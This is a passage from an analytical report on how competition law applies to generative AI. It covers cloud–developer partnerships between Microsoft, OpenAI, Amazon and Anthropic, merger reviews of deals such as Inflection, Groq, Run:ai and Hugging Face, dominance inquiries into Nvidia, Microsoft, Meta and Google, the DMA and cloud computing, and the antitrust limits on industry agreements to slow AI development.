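Outside the agency, the Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the report as a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings. Staff found no illegality, but they had not set out to determine whether the partnerships were illegal. The terms they described on parity, embedded staff and model output are real findings, whether or not one considers them disturbing.

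The report is good evidence that these terms existed and of what some cloud companies hoped to gain, since executives and employees wrote many of the documents for each other and not for a regulator. It is poor evidence of harm, because staff did not use the orders to collect evidence from start-ups, rival clouds or business customers, and had no set of ordinary cloud contracts for comparison. The redactions also hide whether the most restrictive terms were all in one contract, which would be more worrying than one or two in each partnership.

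Ferguson was therefore right that Section 5 cannot support conclusions. But dropping it would have gone too far, because it gives investigators a reasonable list of questions. In a post published with the report, the FTC staff added others, including how cloud companies share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, and whether they might steer customers towards their own models.

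### How OpenAI's deal with Microsoft changed

The contracts have changed a great deal since FTC staff read them. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). By the following spring it also had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026).

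On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the main terms. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI pays 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026).

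Microsoft and OpenAI have ended the exclusivity that concerned FTC staff, but OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft also kept its 27% stake in OpenAI.

Amazon has since also completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times of 31 July. It now has stakes in both of the developers that the FTC studied, although they compete with each other. FTC staff examined each partnership separately and did not have to consider whether a cloud company with stakes in both developers would still want them to compete hard.

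Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, so it can't easily threaten to cut OpenAI off. According to Prior, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an estimate in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

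Microsoft has meanwhile begun to build leading models of its own. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, says it is free to compete directly with OpenAI. This fits the concern about sensitive information and one cloud company's description of its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. But FTC staff redacted that company's name, and Microsoft could have built its models with its own researchers and data.

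### How Anthropic's commitments grew

More is known about Anthropic, because it filed a Form S-1 for a public share sale on 26 October 2026. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, up from $8 billion at the time of the FTC report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which was not one of Anthropic's partners in the FTC study. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, as AIStockWire notes.

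Under the formula for circular spending, with $18 billion invested, $110 billion of cloud spending and the same assumed margin of 50%, Amazon would earn back $37 billion more than it invested. But "circular" no longer describes the arrangement very well. In 2023 Amazon's investment could have covered Anthropic's whole commitment. The commitment is now six times the investment, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

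Anthropic seems better able to pay than it was. Its computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The minimum payments would become a heavy burden if its revenue stopped growing.

In a purer case of circular finance, the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for chips. Anthropic receives no cash, and interest at a normal rate of 9% is added to the debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found these terms in the contracts filed with the S-1. The same filings cap Amazon's stake at 12% and let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

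### Have the developers become more independent?

Both developers can now choose among more suppliers. Anthropic runs on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, as InterCapital points out. So far Amazon's chips have not locked it in, though press reports in 2024 suggested they might, and FTC staff quoted one of those reports. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders also keep control through a special class of shares, and the company has $131 billion on hand, which would make it hard for an investor to dictate terms.

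However, Anthropic has become more dependent on the cloud companies for sales. EconoTimes reports that their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, sales channels and competitors, and two of them are also major investors. They may also see which customers buy which models, the information FTC staff worried about. OpenAI has won the right to sell on every cloud but still owes Microsoft part of its revenue. On balance, both developers are more independent of any single cloud company but much less likely to manage without the large ones as a group.

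Public disclosure of these partnerships is still incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. The two companies named each other in only four of them. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, so outsiders know much less about its contracts.

The concern about other developers' access to computing may have grown. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed AI computing contracts that AIStockWire has counted. This exaggerates their share of all AI computing, because the count takes contracts at face value, includes optional amounts and leaves out what Google and others build for themselves. Smaller developers may also rent computing without announcing it. FTC staff worried mainly that cloud companies would hold back computing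 to protect their partners, but a start-up could now find itself short of chips simply because those two partners have already reserved so many.

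## Can existing competition law deal with these risks?

The French authority designed its 2024 proposals to work largely without new legislation. Officials in Europe and the United States have since had several chances to apply existing law to AI companies, but most of those efforts are unfinished. In an inquiry, officials gather information and may then drop the matter. Formal charges (a statement of objections in the EU and France, usually a lawsuit in the United States) set out an alleged breach that the company can contest. Only a final decision determines whether a company broke the law or may complete a merger, but a court can still overturn it.

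### Partnerships and team hires

Merger rules apply when one company gains enough influence over another, but the threshold varies by jurisdiction. Under EU law, the buyer must gain lasting control, meaning decisive influence over the other company's strategy. A minority stake qualifies if it comes with, for example, a veto over the budget. The UK requires only "material influence" over policy, and a later increase to control counts as a new merger. Germany can review a stake below 25% if it brings "competitively significant influence". The US Clayton Act covers any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer gains no control.

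Three European authorities looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at its hiring of most of Inflection's staff.

| Authority | Microsoft–OpenAI | Microsoft–Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | June 2024: not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control | September 2024: a merger, but the Commission could not review it |
| CMA (UK) | March 2025: no new merger, because Microsoft had not moved from influence to control | September 2024: a merger, and the CMA cleared it |
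| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | November 2023: no review, because OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence | November 2024: a merger, but no review, because Inflection had too little business in Germany |

Officials judged the effect on competition in only one of the six cases, the CMA's review of Inflection. The CMA found that Inflection's chatbot and models had put little competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else. In the other five cases officials stopped before judging this, so those outcomes don't show that the deals were harmless.

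The CMA took about 15 months to conclude that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any customers. A cloud company can therefore gain influence over a developer while it is too small to attract attention, and keep that influence without a review as the developer grows, provided the company never gains control.

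Hiring people is not normally a merger, since employees can leave. But when Microsoft hired a team from Inflection, it also paid for a licence to the company's technology, and all three authorities concluded that the team and the technology together amounted to a business. That conclusion matters for a larger deal that US officials are now examining. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and several other executives. The reported price is $17 billion in Kitson (2026), *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, and $20 billion in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

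According to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026), the Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Investigators are asking whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. They could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called it "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

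Stanciuc expects the case to be difficult because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control and Groq still exists. That defence would be weaker in Europe, where the authorities looked at whether Microsoft had obtained what made Inflection a competitor, even though Microsoft's licence was also non-exclusive and Inflection also survived as a company. US courts do not have to follow the European authorities' approach.

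In a letter to Nvidia about Groq, senators Warren and Blumenthal argued that Nvidia effectively controls which companies can compete in AI. Some of their figures are weak evidence for this. They show AMD's share of PC graphics chips falling from 12% to 7%, but AI developers mostly need chips for data centres.

Even when a partnership is not a merger, its terms can break the rules on restrictive agreements or abuse of dominance. The Commission said in June 2024 that it would question Microsoft about its exclusivity with OpenAI. The two companies loosened that exclusivity before any authority ordered them to.

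### Start-ups with little revenue

A start-up can be worth billions before it has much revenue. A merger meets the EU's main test for review only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. An alternative test starts at €100 million but adds further conditions. Thresholds like these spare officials from reviewing thousands of harmless deals. They work well enough for supermarkets, whose revenue is a fair guide to their importance, but badly for a company whose product is free or unfinished.

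EU countries can refer smaller deals to the Commission. From 2021 the Commission encouraged them to refer even deals they had no power to review themselves, but in September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept such referrals. The case concerned Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes cancer tests. Seven countries that had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft–Inflection then withdrew their requests, so the review ended.

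The one remaining route was a call-in power, which lets competition authorities in Italy and several other countries demand a review of a deal below the usual thresholds. Italy's authority used it on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out work among GPUs, and referred the deal to the European Commission. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, after finding that customers would still have other software to choose from.

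Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review its purchase of Run:ai, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The Commission cleared the purchase, so Nvidia will keep Run:ai whatever the court decides. A broad win for Nvidia would remove the Commission's main remaining way to review small but important takeovers, while a narrow win might only make officials justify each referral more carefully. If Nvidia loses, buyers still won't be able to tell from a start-up's revenue whether a takeover will be reviewed. That uncertainty is a drawback for founders who hope to sell, though companies can reduce it by consulting the authorities early.

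Germany and the United States rely partly on the value of a deal. Germany can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, which Inflection did not. US law requires companies to notify the authorities of most large acquisitions in advance, based largely on the deal's value.

### Nvidia's bid for Hugging Face

The next big test of existing competition law is Nvidia's $12.93 billion bid for Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download open models. The price includes about $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to retain staff, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The site hosts more than three million models and serves over 18 million developers (方, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, 2026).

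Open models are one of the main reasons a company can now sell an AI product without training its own model, so control of the site where people find them could be valuable. If Nvidia had that control and AMD brought out a cheaper chip, Nvidia could rank models tuned for its own chips first, or make the site's new tools work with CUDA months before they work with anything else. AMD's chip would then seem harder to use than it is.

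The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters report that Stan summarises. EconoTimes reports that officials are also asking whether Nvidia could gain leverage over rivals and how the deal would affect Hugging Face's competitors. Nvidia has replied that Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud providers, that users won't need Nvidia's systems, and that the deal will give the site more resources.

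If Nvidia makes that promise voluntarily, it can later change its mind. If an authority makes it a condition of the merger, Nvidia can be punished for breaking it, but officials would have to monitor thousands of small technical choices for years. Promises about interoperability commonly have this weakness.

The inquiry was still at an early stage in late October. According to 方, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or issued a second request, the demand for documents that opens an in-depth US merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

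The EU may lack jurisdiction over the deal. Bologa reports that Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, so it would miss the €250 million threshold even if all its customers were European. EU officials are scrutinising Nvidia's pledge anyway, and ten civil society organisations have asked for an investigation because they fear that Europe will replace its dependence on other companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. The Run:ai ruling is important here because a country with a call-in power could refer the deal.

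### Powerful suppliers and platforms

To prove abuse of dominance or monopolisation, officials must define a market, show that the company has great power in it, and show that it kept rivals out by some means other than offering a better product. Officials would have to overcome Nvidia's defence that it "wins on merit", which Fortune (2024) reported when the US inquiry became public.

| Company and conduct | Authority | Stage reached |
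|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: chips and CUDA | France | Inquiry, nearly complete in July 2026 |
| Nvidia: sales practices and acquisitions | US Justice Department | Inquiry, public since 2024 |
| Arm: use of its processor designs against rivals | FTC | Reported inquiry, 2026 |
| Microsoft: cloud, software licences and AI | FTC | Inquiry, since late 2024 |
| Google: publishers' and YouTube content | European Commission | Formal proceedings, since December 2025 |
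| Meta: rival chatbots on WhatsApp | European Commission | Formal objections, February 2026 |
| Google: contracts for search and Gemini | US federal court | Judgment, September 2025 |

Among the investigations into chips, the French inquiry into Nvidia is the closest to a result. Investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. Nearly three years later, the authority's head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law allows fines of up to 10% of a group's worldwide turnover.

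US officials have been examining how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. In 2024 they looked into claims that it delayed orders from customers who also bought rival processors, and that it made cloud companies buy its networking equipment along with its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* reports that Nvidia denied all of these claims. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* reports that officials have since also asked whether customers could get more chips by buying Groq processors as well. Such a practice could extend Nvidia's power into a market where it faces more competition. But some customers will always wait longer during a shortage, so investigators need evidence that Nvidia chose which customers waited based on what else they bought.

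The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft comes closer to the concerns about cloud partnerships. According to press reports in February 2026, the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors about software licences that make Microsoft's products harder or more expensive to use on other clouds, and about the bundling of AI with other software. The inquiry into tying is still open and has not led to a charge.

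The case about WhatsApp has moved faster. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses, while its own assistant stayed. In December, while still investigating, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban. In February 2026 the European Commission sent Meta formal objections and proposed an interim order. Meta said in March that it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee. Officials got rivals some access within months because they did not have to prove the whole case first, but a high fee could keep chatbots out almost as well as a ban.

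In its case on content, the Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in its AI search summaries without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in the search results. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train models, which rivals are not allowed to do. France has already fined Google over related conduct, but that fine was for breaking commitments, whereas the Commission would have to establish an abuse.

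The clearest final court decision is in the US Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly, which began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The court applied the Sherman Act of 1890 to an AI assistant without difficulty, but it did so five years after the lawsuit began.

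### The DMA and the cloud

The DMA is meant to avoid such delays, because a gatekeeper's duties apply without proof of an abuse. Its list of services includes cloud computing, but no company was designated as a gatekeeper for cloud computing in the first rounds. This is partly because the automatic thresholds count monthly users, a measure that suits social networks better than services that companies buy for their own systems.

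In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the DMA's thresholds. It also began a wider study of whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing, and planned to report by around May 2027. In July 2026 the two gatekeeper investigations were still open, and the French authority was still asking the Commission to consider regulating Model-as-a-Service, as it had first proposed two years earlier.

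Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation, so even if the Commission had designated both clouds at the end of 2026, the duties would not have applied before mid-2027. The duties might also not cover part of the problem, since lawmakers wrote the DMA for services such as app stores and search engines. A duty to let customers move their data would help a developer leave a cloud, but it would not stop the cloud from giving its own model team first access to chips. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

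### Agreements between AI companies on safety

AI developers now want to coordinate with their competitors, which competition law normally discourages. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He asked Washington to mediate talks between competitors or to allow such talks through a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

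The legal difficulty is that companies compete on quality and speed as well as price. Suppose three developers agree to hold back their best models for six months. Customers wait longer for a better product, and no developer has to fear losing customers to a rival in the meantime. Safety advocates like the idea for that last reason, since a company that slows down alone may lose its business. If the developers only share a way of detecting cyberattacks, each remains free to release what it likes, and the risk is much smaller.

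An agreement between competitors can break competition law even if they have good motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as necessary for public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The agreement was illegal because it restricted technical development, even though it did not fix prices. EU law allows restrictive agreements that bring consumers enough benefit, but only if the restriction is indispensable and leaves real competition in place.

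Officials responded quickly to Amodei. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The next day Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them set the pace (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*), though her invitation does not exempt the labs from EU competition law. On 17 September, Law360 reports, the EU's antitrust chief raised the need to regulate AI companies, while a senior US official reserved judgement on the proposed cooperation.

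Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they rely almost entirely on public statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They will have to show that the companies agreed on limits and did not only discuss them, and that subscribers lost something a court can measure. Because this is a private claim, it does not show that any authority thinks the companies broke the law.

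Critics of the exemption suspect a commercial motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Miller, a practising lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan.

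Formal guidance is still missing. In December 2024 the US agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they were preparing new ones in July 2026, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the business group asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI safety agreements. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports. One feared that if officials accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. Another preferred direct regulation, which would avoid much of the legal problem because a company can obey a safety law without its rivals' agreement. Parts of the EU's AI Act already work this way. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks,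 whatever their competitors do.

### Slow law or little harm?

Authorities have made few final decisions about generative AI, and none has blocked a major AI partnership. One explanation is that companies have done little that is illegal. European officials cleared both of the deals they assessed on their merits, Inflection and Run:ai. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown into powerful competitors with money from the companies that were thought to threaten them, and OpenAI has since gained the right to sell through any cloud provider. US authorities have had broad powers over acquisitions throughout but have not sued over these partnerships.

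But two clearances are a small sample, and both involved fairly minor companies. The OpenAI partnership, by far the most important, never received a full merger assessment in Europe. The inquiries into Nvidia and Microsoft are unfinished, so they can't count as evidence of innocence. Companies may also have changed their contracts because officials were watching, in which case the law had an effect that doesn't appear in any decision.

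The French authority's confidence in existing law seems best justified for conduct. Tying, exclusivity and refusal of access are old offences, and officials have had little trouble applying them to AI. Their problem is how long cases take, and the WhatsApp case suggests that interim orders would help more than another statute. The authority's confidence is harder to defend for takeovers. A €250 million turnover test can miss a company that a buyer will pay $12.93 billion for. The remaining way to review such a deal depends on a court ruling and on which countries can call in mergers below their thresholds. France had no such power in January 2025, when its authority opened a consultation on reviewing these mergers. One option was to create a call-in power, which would require legislation.
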